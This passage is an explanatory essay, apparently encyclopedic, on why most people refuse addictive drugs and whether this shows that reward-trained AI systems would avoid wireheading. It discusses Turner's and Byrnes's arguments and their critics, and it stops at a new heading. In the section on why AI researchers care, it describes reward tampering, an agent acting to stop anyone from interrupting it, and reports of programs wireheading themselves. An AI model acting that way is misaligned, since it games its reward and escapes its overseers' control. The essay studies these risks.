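# Why most people refuse addictive drugs, and what that says about reward-seeking in AI

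## What is the dispute about drugs and reward?

Heroin is an opioid, in the same family as morphine. It produces intense pleasure by acting on the brain's reward system, the circuits that reinforce eating, sex and other useful behaviour. People can buy it illegally in many countries, and most adults know it feels good, yet most people never try it. In the 2024 household survey run by SAMHSA, the US agency for substance use and mental health, 2.3% of people aged 12 and over reported ever having used heroin, and 0.2% had used it in the past year. The lifetime figures for cocaine and marijuana were 14.7% and 47.5%. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* put past-year heroin users at 581,000, in a population of about 290 million.

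Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in most people's refusal of addictive drugs because many AI systems, like people, learn partly from reward. Some conclude that a learner shaped by reward can come to care about other things, and will then refuse to pursue reward for its own sake. Others answer that heroin's harms outweigh its pleasure, so refusing it shows very little about what a learner would do if the reward outweighed the harm.

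The exact number of people who use drugs such as heroin is uncertain, but most people do not use them. *Comparison of heroin and fentanyl use in US nationally representative surveys* reports past-year use of either heroin or illicitly made fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, from the government survey and a second national survey. The estimates were 0.52% and 1.05%. The government survey also misses homeless people outside shelters. Even so, by the higher estimate, about 99 people in 100 used neither drug that year.

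The claim that heroin can be bought needs qualifying. The reference site Drug Policy Facts quotes the 2022 Monitoring the Future survey of American school pupils, in which at most 12% of final-year pupils thought heroin would be easy to get, compared with 70% for marijuana. (The survey's report attributes availability largely to friendship circles, so a drug that few people use will also seem hard to find.) Buyers may also not get heroin at all. NDEWS (2025), an American early-warning project on drugs, collected Reddit posts in which people complained that products sold as heroin now consist mostly of fentanyl and other adulterants. European users reported steadier access to real heroin. Online complaints are weak evidence about a whole market, but they suggest that many Americans who refuse "heroin" today are refusing something more dangerous than heroin.

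### How reward shapes a learner

Reinforcement learning is learning in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. Reward is the quantity, in a brain or a training program, that strengthens whatever behaviour or thought led to it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The person thinks that an evening with friends would be fun, remembers that the shop is near, takes out a wallet, lifts a slice and takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of the earlier thoughts and actions the reward strengthens. Those thoughts and actions then come more readily the next time the person is in a similar situation.

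The learner also needs some way to choose before the reward arrives. That is the job of the value function, the learner's current estimate of how good a situation or plan is, built from past reward. A simple rule for updating it is:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

Suppose the person expects the pizza to be worth 2 units, the meal turns out to be worth 6, and the learning rate is one half. The estimate rises to 4 after the first meal, 5 after a second equally good one, and 5.5 after a third. A slightly more complex rule also passes value back to whatever reliably comes before the meal, so eventually the sight of the shop's sign is enough to make the person cross the street. The estimate guides that choice some minutes before the reward arrives.

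Much of the dispute depends on the difference between the reward signal and the value function. In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx compares the two to eyesight. A signal on the retina updates a person's sense of how far away an object is, but that sense is about the object, not the retina. On this account, reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, and manufactured reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. Not everyone would accept the comparison. A learner might come to care about the pizza, the company or the reward, and the update rule alone does not determine which.

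The brain learns this way only loosely. Some neurons that release the chemical dopamine fire more when a reward beats expectations and less when it falls short, which resembles the term in brackets above. But people also have inborn reflexes and fears, and they can reason about things that have never happened to them. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why organisms do not fake their own rewards, describes these as layers, with fixed reflexes at the bottom, then learning by association, then explicit beliefs about the world, and concern for other people on top. The reward signal is also not the same as pleasure. People hear that heroin feels good, which is a different claim from saying that it strengthens the behaviour that led to it, even if both are true.

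### What counts as wireheading

Wireheading means getting reward by acting on the reward system itself instead of doing what normally produces reward. The word goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes how a rat in that experiment pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Some rats in experiments of this kind kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk.

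How broadly to define wireheading is partly a matter of taste. Tomasik applies the term to drugs, since they mimic natural pleasure signals, and mentions a friend's suggestion that junk food, films and video games are moving society as a whole in the same direction. If those count, nearly everyone wireheads a little every day and there is no general refusal to explain, but if only electrodes count, hardly anyone has ever had the chance to refuse. Heroin became the standard example because it acts on the reward system far more directly than a dessert does, and people can buy it.

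### Two readings of the same refusal

On the values reading, people refuse drugs mainly because they care about other things and want to go on caring about them. An adult considering heroin judges it by present attachments, such as loved ones, work, a faith or a cause, and can foresee that a habit might replace them with a desire for more heroin. Even if the pleasure is as great as people say, it counts for little because pleasure was never the person's main goal. Tomasik illustrates the idea with a weighted sum, in which a parent's own happiness has a weight of 1 and the happiness of each of two children a weight of 0.5. The parent would decline a machine that creates the false belief that the whole family is happy (a variant of Robert Nozick's "experience machine"), because it would raise the parent's own term but leave the children with nobody to look after them. On this reading, few people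 would take even a cheap, safe drug that never lost its effect if it crowded out the rest of life.

The costs reading is the view that people refuse drugs mainly because of tolerance, side effects, price, stigma and legal penalties. Tolerance is the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use, so that the user needs more for the same result. Heroin offers a few hours of pleasure that fades with repetition, and its users risk overdose, withdrawal, arrest, lost wages and their neighbours' contempt. Someone who cared only about their own lifetime pleasure, and who could plan ahead, would refuse it for those reasons. People readily accept pleasures with fewer drawbacks, such as coffee and sweets. Even Turner, who defends the values reading, thinks that most people who were not really hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. On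 the costs reading, many people would take a cheap, safe drug that never lost its effect, and refusing heroin does not show that someone would refuse such a drug.

Both views can be partly true. Some abstainers might refuse a drug on any terms, while others would take a better one but don't realize it, and one person can have both kinds of reason. This is compatible with Turner's position, since Turner accepts that intelligent learners will probably care about reward to some degree, though less than they care about other things.

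The mixed view makes the two readings harder to tell apart. Losing custody of a child because of heroin seems to fit the costs reading, but it is a loss only to someone who cares about the child. Prison is miserable for the prisoner and also takes a wage away from a family. A loss belongs to the costs reading if it matters to the person because it would lower their own future reward, and to the values reading if it matters for the sake of the thing lost. Asking people will rarely settle which it is, because "It would wreck my life" is a natural answer and fits either reading.

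### Why AI researchers care

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. A program gives each attempt at a task a numerical score, or reward, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A capable enough system might work out where its reward comes from and interfere with the code, data or people that set it. Researchers call this reward tampering. AISafety.info points out that it could be harmless if the system set its reward to the maximum and then did nothing more. The worry is that a powerful system might also take steps to make sure nobody can interrupt it.

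There is a theoretical case for expecting such behaviour. Hibbard describes a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined giving a reinforcement-learning agent a "delusion box", a device the agent could use to raise the reward it observed. They showed that the agent would choose to use it. But their agent was idealised and defined from the start as a reward maximiser, so the result doesn't show whether training produces anything like such an agent in practice.

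People who refuse addictive drugs seem to be a counterexample to the idea that agents trained by reward will always seek it. If reward-trained humans turn down available reward, reward-trained machines might too. One participant in the discussion of *towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and claimed that whatever determines whether humans wirehead also determines whether reinforcement-learning agents do.

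Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to Turner's essay that the human analogy is pretty weak evidence, because human brains seem to have a lot going on besides a search for behaviour that earns high reward. The way parents want their children to succeed, or the way people fear death, does not look to him like something that reward learning alone would produce. Even if the values reading is right about people, their refusal might rest on inborn concerns that nobody has built into a machine, which would weaken the argument about AI. Some people, though, do pursue reward above almost everything else, and Turner calls them the strongest remaining evidence that a trained learner can come to value reward for its own sake.

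### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about drugs and AI tend to mix three questions: why people do not start using drugs, why users stop or continue, and what a learner would do if it had a better route to reward. Evidence about one question can be nearly useless for answering another.

Someone deciding whether to start taking a drug knows about it only from what others say. Their attachments are intact, and experience of the drug has not changed their value function. The 2.3% lifetime figure and most of the values reading concern this decision.

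A user deciding whether to continue is in a different position from someone deciding whether to start. Experience has changed the user's estimate of what the drug is worth, and withdrawal may have added a new reason to take it. In SAMHSA's 2024 survey, fewer than one in ten Americans who had ever used heroin had used it in the past year. That is not a rate of quitting, because the survey cannot count former users who have died, and some who stopped using heroin may have switched to fentanyl. The rats that pressed the bar are like users, because they had already felt the current. Their pressing shows how strongly the current drove them to continue, but not whether an animal that could have understood the offer beforehand would have accepted it. It could even be that most people never start because of their values, and that some users never stop because their values have changed.

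Ordinary drug statistics are least informative about the question that matters most for AI, which is what a learner would do with a better route to reward, one that was cheap, reliable, and free of tolerance and bodily harm. No street drug meets that description. The answer may also depend on how the learner is built. Tomasik expects a simple reinforcement learner to wirehead if it stumbles on the means, like a light-seeking robot that ends up permanently pressed against a bulb. A more sophisticated agent could consider rewriting its own goals so that they always registered as fully satisfied. It would go ahead if it judged the plan by the goals it would have afterwards, but refuse if it judged the plan by its current goals. Tomasik thought that advanced AI systems would mostly be the kind that refuses, but was not sure, having heard of actual AI programs that had wireheaded themselves.

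## Why do some say that people refuse drugs because of their values?

Anyone who says that people refuse drugs because of their values has to explain how a brain that learns from reward could come to care about other things, and why those concerns would win out when reward is available. Alex Turner's 2022 essay is the best-known attempt. Turner was arguing against the common expectation that an AI system trained by reward will end up wanting reward, and used people and drugs mainly as illustrations. Hibbard had given a shorter version in 2013, based on introspection. Hibbard cares about health and family now, and would stop caring about them after becoming a methamphetamine addict.

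### How reward could build other values

Turner argues that credit assignment strengthens the thoughts a person has just before a reward arrives. In the pizza example, these are thoughts about friends, the nearby shop and the slice in front of them. Few are about reward, so the person becomes keener on friends and pizza. Reward can also create new lines of thought, such as a rule against buying pizza when nearly full, but Turner argues that it does not automatically create thoughts about reward. If someone was thinking "eating this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would be strengthened, and after enough repetitions they might pursue reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen but sees no reason to expect it by default. Similarly, nobody expects a robot rewarded for putting away rubbish in a blue room to become obsessed with blue walls, even though the walls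 were there each time it was rewarded.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks of the brain as a reinforcement learner, suggests why early values might last. Under the update rule from the pizza example, the learner's estimate changes only when the reward differs from what it expected. Once "an evening with friends" predicts a reward of 6 and a reward of 6 arrives, the estimate stays the same, so a later thought about reward gains little value of its own. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking: an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light. This supports the values reading only if thoughts about the world come before thoughts about reward, as they presumably do in small children.

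One objection is that training favours whatever earns the most reward, so it should favour learners that want reward. Turner replies that evolution favoured whatever spread its genes, yet it did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then wanting the goal, wanting red things and wanting reward all earn the same score. Reward-seeking therefore remains possible, and Turner concedes that varied training might encourage it. Solving mazes and writing sonnets have little in common except the reward, so both could strengthen thoughts about it. Human lives are varied too, which may be one reason why most people care at least somewhat about feeling good.

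Finally, suppose the robot discovers a shortcut, a button that delivers its reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to want to press it more, and that it would then leave the rubbish on the floor. Since it cares about clearing up the rubbish, it doesn't press the button. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. The reasoning works for almost any goal, because most goals are less likely to be achieved if whoever is pursuing them stops caring about them.

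Refusing for this reason requires foresight. A learner that hit the button by accident, before it could understand the consequences, would learn to hit it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. The argument is therefore consistent with the rats that kept pressing the bar, since a rat cannot foresee how the current will change its motives.

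### Cocaine on the far side of the world

Some theorems about reinforcement learning seem to count against all this. They are called convergence theorems, and they give conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. One method with such a guarantee, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimate for every situation and repeatedly recalculates each entry:

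value of a situation = the highest available (reward now + discount × value of the next situation)

The discount makes distant rewards count for less. Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose that taking it is worth 1,000, that the journey takes 20 steps without any reward, and that the discount is 0.9. At the start of the journey, the drug is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰, or about 122. Staying at home gives a reward of 5 per step forever, which is worth only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50. Each round of recalculation passes the drug's value back by one step, so after about 20 rounds the value reaches the learner's home and the learner sets off to take the drug.

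Nobody's brain forces them to make that trip, and Turner explains this by arguing that the theorems' conditions do not hold in real life. The theorems require the table to already contain the drug's true reward. A learner that has to discover rewards by experience gets a comparable guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every situation, and a person who tried everything even once would soon die. Jonathan Stray commented that reinforcement learning maximises reward only within the limits of how the learner explores. People who never try cocaine do not update their estimates with its reward.

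This refutes a supposed proof that reward learners must seek out drugs, but it does not explain why most people don't travel to get them. As another commenter pointed out, some people travel abroad for easier access to drugs, and the risks and uncertainties would deter many sensible people whatever their values. People can also learn about a reward without trying it. Most adults have heard that cocaine feels good, so something must be stopping that knowledge from becoming a desire.

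### What changes with the first dose

Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is confident that it would produce very intense feelings, yet finds the thought of taking it mostly neutral. Byrnes's explanation is that the value function learns from rewards a person has actually felt, and hardly at all from hearsay or papers about dopamine, so a person can't become addicted to cocaine just by reading about it.

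Under the update rule, a person's estimate of a drug's reward changes only when they take it. Suppose cocaine delivers a reward of 10, the learning rate is one half, and the person values an evening with friends at 6. The estimate for cocaine starts at 0 and stays there however much the person reads about it. It rises to 5 after one dose and 7.5 after two, which is more than the value of the evening with friends. (Real learning must be slower or face more opposition, since many people who try addictive drugs never become dependent.) But the person decides whether to take the first dose while the estimate is still 0.

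*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) describes people who avoid a highly addictive drug as acting on their value function against their reward function, the inborn rule that determines how much reward each experience brings. Some people in effect edit their reward function. A person with a drinking problem may take disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids. They are a more impressive example than someone who has never tried the drug, because they act against a reward they have already felt. But their behaviour also fits the explanation that people refuse drugs to avoid the harmful consequences. Someone who cared only about their own comfort might take naltrexone to avoid years of withdrawal and poverty.

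Byrnes's account also weakens one argument for the values reading. If most people feel no desire at the thought of cocaine, many of them have never wanted it, and they don't need strong attachments or a careful view of the risks to turn it down. Low rates of drug use probably reflect a great deal of this indifference, along with refusals based on attachments or risks.

### Weak and strong drives to wirehead

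Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, which is being willing to do anything to get it. If wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good, almost everyone has the weak drive but almost no one has the strong one. Byrnes thinks a learner avoids the strong drive automatically, as long as credit assignment has at least once attached value to something other than reward or feeling good. Avoiding the weak drive looks much harder, and might require someone to find the concept of reward inside the learner and disconnect it manually.

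The weak drive is compatible with the view that people refuse drugs because of what they would lose by taking them. A person who cares about many things, including pleasure, may still take a drug if it threatens the others only slightly. If people lack the strong drive, we can conclude that they would not give up everything else for reward, but not how much they would give up.

To explore what people want instead of reward, Byrnes imagined offering pills to a mathematician who hopes to prove a famous theorem. One pill gives a false memory of having proved it, and Byrnes expects the mathematician to refuse. Another gives the same motivating feeling that a proof would bring, but no discovery and no admiration from colleagues. The mathematician would recognise this as something like cocaine and refuse it too, but would welcome a pill that led to a different important discovery and real admiration.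 Byrnes explains this by proposing that people have inborn drives to satisfy curiosity and to be liked or admired, and that they come to want the things that satisfy those drives. The mathematician's responses are untested guesses.

### One choice, scored twice

All these versions of the argument assume that people judge a change in their values by the values they have now. A hypothetical drug shows how much this matters. It is free, legal and harmless to the body, and it never loses its effect. Its only drawback is that users come to care about little else, and so neglect their families and their work.

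Suppose a person now gives family a weight of 1, work a weight of 0.5 and the drug's pleasure a weight of 0.2. After addiction, the weights would be 0.3, 0.1 and 1.5. The table shows how much of each thing the person would have, and the weighted totals.

| Choice | Family | Work | Drug's pleasure | Total by present values | Total by later values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 3.6 |
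| Accept | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 16 |

By the person's present values, refusing scores 13 and accepting scores 5.5. By the values they would have after addiction, accepting scores 16 and refusing scores 3.6, so an addicted user would see no reason to regret the choice. A planner that wanted only the highest total, measured by whatever values it held at the time, would compare 13 with 16 and accept. The claim that people refuse because of their values is right only if they compare 13 with 5.5, judging both choices by their present values.

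Now suppose that the drug did not change the person's weights or interfere with family or work. Accepting would then score 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 by their present values, and they would take it. In this example, the person refuses the first drug because it would make them neglect things they care about, not because they object to pleasure. This explanation is more specific than saying that people "don't want to wirehead", and it implies that someone can accept a harmless pleasure without abandoning their values.

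People do not refuse every change to their values. Byrnes gives the example of someone midway through a long campaign to prevent nuclear war, who would turn down a drug or a meditation workshop that would make them content with the world as it is. But Byrnes also notes that people are often happy to see their desires change over the decades, and attribute this to getting wiser. Many people choose to become parents knowing that it will change their priorities. Anyone who explains drug refusal by people's values must therefore also explain why people see addiction as a corruption of their values but accept some other changes as growth. This is probably because addiction damages what they already care about, while they expect parenthood to add to it.

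### Is learning from reward the whole story?

Byrnes holds that the brain is a reinforcement learner, and he concludes from people's refusal of cocaine that reinforcement learning need not lead to wanting it. A correspondent of his argued instead that, because people do not want cocaine, learning from reward within a lifetime cannot fully explain what they want.

The correspondent worried about an AI agent that gets reward when someone presses a red button. A simple agent would enjoy watching videos of the button, and a smarter one would care about the button itself. An even smarter one would notice the wire running from the button to its own reward circuit. Keeping the agent interested in the button rather than the circuit would take delicate engineering. The correspondent suggested that evolution had already solved this problem in people by building in a concern for the real world.

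Byrnes replied that the agent would soon lose interest in videos, because they would bring no reward and it would learn from the disappointment. Similarly, a depressed person who feels nothing from their favourite music soon stops playing it. The wire, by contrast, would bring reward, so the agent would get hooked if it tried it. But even if it understood the wire, an agent that already loved the button being pressed would see rewiring as destroying the best thing in the world and brainwashing itself into no longer minding.

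The reply shows how an agent could keep caring about the button, but not how often training would produce such an agent. Byrnes also agrees that inborn drives matter a great deal. In the 2025 essay, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have inborn social drives that make them care about others, and adds that nobody yet knows how to write those drives into an AI's reward function. A parent who refuses heroin for the sake of a child may well be relying on one of these drives. So even if Byrnes is right about how refusal works, the values people protect by refusing may come as much from evolution as from learning.

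Others doubt the account of learning itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner has since said that his 2022 essay was about a narrower group of methods, which adjust behaviour directly without using a model of the world to plan ahead. He also said that the training of language models may well strengthen thoughts about reward from early on. People plan ahead all the time, so Byrnes's version, in which a value function judges imagined plans, fits human refusals better than the methods Turner had mainly analysed.

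### Drugs as a trap

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) returned to the claim that developers use reward to adjust a system, and that the system need not come to seek it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) In the discussion that followed, one commenter said that the drug analogy was not especially strong evidence about anything, and that it would count against wireheading only if the brain were a simple learner trained on pleasure and pain. The commenter thought the brain was more likely to be a "metacognitive" agent, one that also reasons about its own learning. Such an agent can recognise a drug as a trap, an action that leads somewhere bad and is hard to undo, without taking it first.

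This is a serious problem for the values explanation, because an agent could avoid traps while caring only about its own long-run reward. Byrnes answered that we could still learn something about future AI systems from human refusals if those systems were metacognitive too, and asked whether a metacognitive agent was just one kind of reinforcement learner. The commenter said it was not, at least in the usual sense.

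An agent that cares only about its own reward would have no reason to refuse a drug that reliably gave it great pleasure for life. But it would have reason to refuse heroin, as would the kind of agent Turner describes, so refusing heroin fits both accounts.

### People who do want reward

Turner accepts that strongly reward-seeking agents cannot be ruled out, because some people do value reward strongly. Turner tentatively suggests that such people are the exception because a learner starts to care about reward only after it cares about other things, so the desire for reward usually stays secondary. Turner describes this model as weakly held. It predicts that people with few other attachments would be easier to persuade to take drugs, but so does the view that people refuse drugs because of what they could lose, since these people have less to lose.

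Another participant in the discussion of Byrnes's 2025 essay found it plausible that people will want to wirehead once they have thought about it for long enough. This person would still wait, because they might discover a good reason not to do it, and because wireheading could last longer and be better once they had more resources and security. Both reasons could eventually disappear. Someone who thinks this way turns down reward today as firmly as a devoted parent does, but would accept a good enough offer.

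## Why do others say that people refuse drugs because of their costs?

Critics of the view that people refuse heroin because of their values think that even someone who cared only about reward would refuse it, because the pleasure fades and the harm outweighs it. So a parent's refusal doesn't show that they care about their children rather than only about their own future pleasure.

Suppose the first dose of a drug brings 20 units more reward than an ordinary day, and each later daily dose brings half as much as the last. The extra reward never totals more than 40 units, however long the person continues. If illness, debt and lost friends also take away 2 units a day for two years, the loss is 1,460 units, so someone who wanted only reward would refuse. If the drug instead brought 20 extra units every day and did no harm, the same person would take it and gain 14,600 units over the two years.

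The same arithmetic can explain why some people do take drugs. The commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* who noted that some people travel for drugs also said that some become addicted, while others use small or moderate amounts for years. They suggested that addicted users may have misjudged the long-run consequences or discounted the future too heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the fading pleasure in the example is worth about 36 units at the start and the harm only about 20, so an impatient reward-seeker would take the drug even though a patient one would refuse it.

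This flexibility is also a weakness. If abstainers, moderate users and addicted users can all be reward-seekers with different amounts of patience, then counting how many people take drugs isn't enough to refute the view that people refuse drugs because of their costs.

### Which costs would a better drug remove?

The costs differ in how much they depend on the particular drug. The table compares heroin with an imaginary drug. Like the one described earlier, this drug is free, legal and physically harmless, but nobody yet knows how it would change its users' desires.

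| Kind of cost | Heroin today | The imaginary drug |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Overdose, withdrawal, fading pleasure | None |
| Financial | Price, lost earnings | Lost earnings, if users stop working |
| Legal | Arrest, prison, a criminal record | None |
| Social | Stigma, neglected family and friends | Neglect, if users lose interest in other people; perhaps some stigma |
| Uncertainty | Unknown contents, unknown reaction, unknown risk of addiction | Unknown effect on what the user will want later |

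Most of the remaining costs arise because a drug can change what its users want. A better drug might make this worse, since users would be more likely to neglect friends and work for a pleasure that never fades. But a pure reward-seeker would not mind this very much. If the drug gave them all the reward they wanted, they would not miss their friends, and they would need only enough money or help to stay alive and keep taking it.

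Uncertainty can deter even people who would enjoy a drug and come to no harm. A person cannot safely test whether a drug will kill them. Published research is only a partial guide, because trial volunteers usually get measured doses from a reliable supplier and street users do not. Someone who knows several users who died may therefore refuse drugs, or stop taking them, without having been harmed personally. A better drug would remove the doubt about its contents, but the first users would still have to guess how it would change them.

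Bodily harm alone does not deter people. The World Health Organization estimated that alcohol caused about one in twenty deaths worldwide in 2016, yet drinking is common and socially accepted in much of the world. One drink is far less risky than one injection of street heroin, so drinkers might be weighing the risks sensibly. But the comparison suggests that the law, other people's opinions and the speed of the harm also matter a great deal.

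A drug without costs may also be impossible. Econlib's *Mind drugs* quotes the economist David Friedman, who expects people to get better at making drugs that give pleasure without serious side effects, unless "it is pleasure itself that is the problem". He makes this exception because evolution is much better than people at producing useful compounds. If more pleasure were simply good for us, our bodies would presumably make more of it already. This is a reason for caution, but evolution favours reproduction, not happiness. Constant bliss may have been bad for our ancestors because it kept them from looking for food or mates, which would matter less to someone who already has plenty of food.

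### Critics who think that people do pursue reward

Some of Turner's critics claim only that refusing drugs proves nothing. Others think that people do pursue reward. In another discussion of Turner's views, one participant guessed that many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably, and that people refuse drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward.

A cognitive neuroscientist who had studied dopamine argued that people pursue reward but do it badly. People seem to estimate future reward by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly averaging how good or bad each one feels. Someone offered a place in Nozick's experience machine pictures leaving their family behind, which feels bad enough to outweigh a long list of pleasures. On this account, they refuse because they have miscalculated the reward, even though the refusal looks like devotion. The neuroscientist concluded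 that more rational and capable people will pursue reward more accurately, and expected the same of AI systems that plan ahead.

Another participant objected that some very rational people give up reward for the things they hold most dear. Even if clever people were slightly more hedonistic on average, this would not show that everyone else was mistaken, just as a link between intelligence and liking classical music would not show that clever K-pop fans were confused. The same participant noticed something odd about far-sighted hedonism, which the costs reading relies on to explain why a reward-seeker would refuse heroin. A person who gives up pleasure now to be happy decades later is working for a future self who can feel almost like somebody else. If people can do that, they may also be able to work for a child or a cause.

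Gwern, who thinks that both people and language models pursue reward, describes two small neural networks that choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. Then the reward moves to the right lever. A network without any memory keeps choosing the left. A network that receives a record of its recent rewards has been trained by reward to look for reward, so after about five tries with none, it switches to the right without further training. A person can switch even faster, after simply hearing that the reward has moved. This casts doubt on Byrnes's suggestion that people feel no pull towards cocaine because they have only heard about it. Hearing about a reward can motivate people, as when they cross town to try a restaurant that a friend recommended. But the network's only task in Gwern's example is to get reward, so the example cannot show whether it would choose reward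 over finishing some other task.

In a similar case, Turner imagined an agent that had earned 1 unit of reward for each raspberry it collected and could now enter a maze to reach a blueberry worth 100. He thought that a reflective agent would stay out to avoid becoming a blueberry-seeker, just as the robot leaves its reward button alone. Another critic replied that an agent able to foresee this change must also foresee the large reward that causes it, and that any sensible planner would get the blueberry unless it had some other reason not to. A third participant defended Turner, arguing that such an agent chooses by its value function, which may differ from its prediction of reward. The critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing program that learns to plan ahead, would take the blueberry.

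The critic argued that people turn down drugs, though they are pleasurable, because pleasure is only one part of what people want. Their long-term plans aim more at "empowerment", roughly the ability to get whatever they may want later, and on this view addiction destroys that ability. This argument explains refusal by the costs of drugs, but it also implies that people are not pure reward-seekers, since they want power as well as pleasure.

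The disagreement extends to prominent AI researchers. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. As Turner understood it, Bengio cited Cohen's paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* and claimed that systems trained by reinforcement learning will, by default, maximise reward even in situations unlike their training. Bengio seemed to soften the claim when Turner challenged it. Another commenter suspected that the two had misunderstood each other. Bengio may have meant that training searches for behaviour that earns high reward, which could be true even if, as Turner argued, the trained system doesn't want reward.

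### Is tasty food a better example?

The commenter who mentioned travelling for drugs proposed delicious food as a better example of human wireheading, since it is legal, widely available and rarely disapproved of. Another participant called obesity the first real-life case of wireheading, at least in a weak sense, because food became much more rewarding during the twentieth century. If people overindulge once a pleasure becomes easy to get and socially accepted, perhaps they avoid drugs mainly because of the costs.

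Turner thought this was a good but weak point, and slight evidence that an AI would care a lot about reward. But many people, including Turner, don't care much about delicious food, and the vast majority don't build their lives around it or any other sensory pleasure. The commenter agreed, and added that eating is naturally limited because people get full. Yet very few people look for ways around fullness so they can keep eating, which suggests that fullness isn't the only thing stopping them.

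Food is a weaker test than it seems, because both readings predict that people will enjoy it. A good dinner rarely threatens anyone's family or work, so people who care about those things have no reason to refuse it. Neither reading easily explains why people overeat to the point of illness. Overeating harms the health that people say they value, and a far-sighted reward-seeker would avoid it for the same reason it would avoid heroin. It may mostly show that people often fail to do what they have planned.

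Finally, the commenter widened the list of rewards, arguing that brains also come with a desire for acceptance and status, and that even writing clever comments on a forum might be a way to enjoy looking intelligent. On this view, someone who leaves the table to see friends may be exchanging one reward for another. This could be true, but if every preference counts as reward-seeking, no choice between food, friends and work could count against the theory. The narrower claim that matters for wireheading is that people want the feeling friends give them more than they want the friends, and would accept the feeling alone if someone offered it.

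### Why don't more people want a better drug?

If costs are the main reason for refusal, many people should be disappointed that heroin is so harmful and eager for something better. Some people are, and from their point of view the trouble with heroin is that it is badly designed. *Wireheading Done Right* discusses the known pitfalls of current wireheading methods, proposes a system to overcome them, and argues that wireheading of this kind might save humanity from the dangers of unchecked evolution.

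Most people show no such interest, and they usually say they would refuse the experience machine. Those who think people refuse drugs because of their costs can reply that people have little reason to long for a drug that doesn't exist. People who have learned that every drug has a catch may also keep suspecting one when a philosopher tells them to imagine there is none. And people may exaggerate their opposition in public. *Wireheading Done Right* suggests that opposing wireheading can be a way to appear intellectually sophisticated. These replies are reasonable ways to explain away the lack of interest, but they provide no positive evidence that people would accept.

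One participant in a LessWrong discussion thought that people might end up wireheading even though few would choose it today, because future technology could change their desires far more thoroughly than heroin does. If people keep making small changes to what they want, each change could make the next more attractive, until they accept something they would have rejected at the start. Another participant expected people to move away from wireheading, because there are many more books about resisting temptation, such as diet books and guides to saving money, than about learning to be satisfied with being fat or poor. We might expect people who only wanted to feel satisfied to buy the second kind. This evidence is rough, because being fat or poor also makes life less pleasant, so a patient reward-seeker might buy the diet book too.

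Another LessWrong participant considered entering a simulated life much better than the real one, and imagined changes that would remove each objection to it. One change would let people in different simulations meet, or let people outside talk to those inside. With these changes and no hidden catch, the participant would enter with only negligible misgivings, as we would expect if people refuse because of costs. But a pure reward-seeker would not have needed contact with real people, because simulated friends who seemed just as real would have been just as rewarding.

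## What evidence could tell values and costs apart?

Changing an offer one feature at a time, as the person considering a simulated life did, is a good way to find out why someone turns it down. A single refusal reveals much less. To see why, suppose that a person takes a drug if:

expected reward > costs + loss by present values

The costs are whatever would deter a pure reward-seeker, and the loss is the damage to things the person cares about for their own sake.

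Ana, Ben and Carla each expect a reward of 10 from heroin, and all three refuse it.

| Person | Costs | Loss by present values | Total | Choice now | Choice if costs fell to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 0 | 12 | Refuse | Take |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 12 | Refuse | Take |
| Carla | 1 | 11 | 12 | Refuse | Refuse |

The refusals alone show that each total is at least 10, but not how it divides between the costs and the loss. Economists call this an identification problem. Several versions of the model fit the data equally well, and more refusals of the same kind would not help. There may also be no single reason for a refusal. Ben, for example, would take the drug if either the costs or the loss disappeared.

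We could learn more by lowering the costs gradually. Ben would switch once they fell below 4, because his expected reward exceeds his loss by 4. But so would someone who expected a reward of only 4 and no loss. That person resembles Byrnes, who feels almost no pull towards cocaine. We therefore also need to know how much reward people expect.

Real abstainers give reasons of all these kinds. Non-users in *Careers in ecstasy use* feared the drug's immediate effects and the damage to their health, which are costs. Some feared addiction, which could be a cost, a loss or both. Others believed they didn't need ecstasy to enjoy themselves, so they expected little extra reward. A number seemed to follow a strict moral principle without weighing the consequences. The model can represent such a principle as a very large loss, but a rule against drugs differs from devotion to family or work, and it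 might not stop someone from accepting reward by another route.

### Why costs and values blend together

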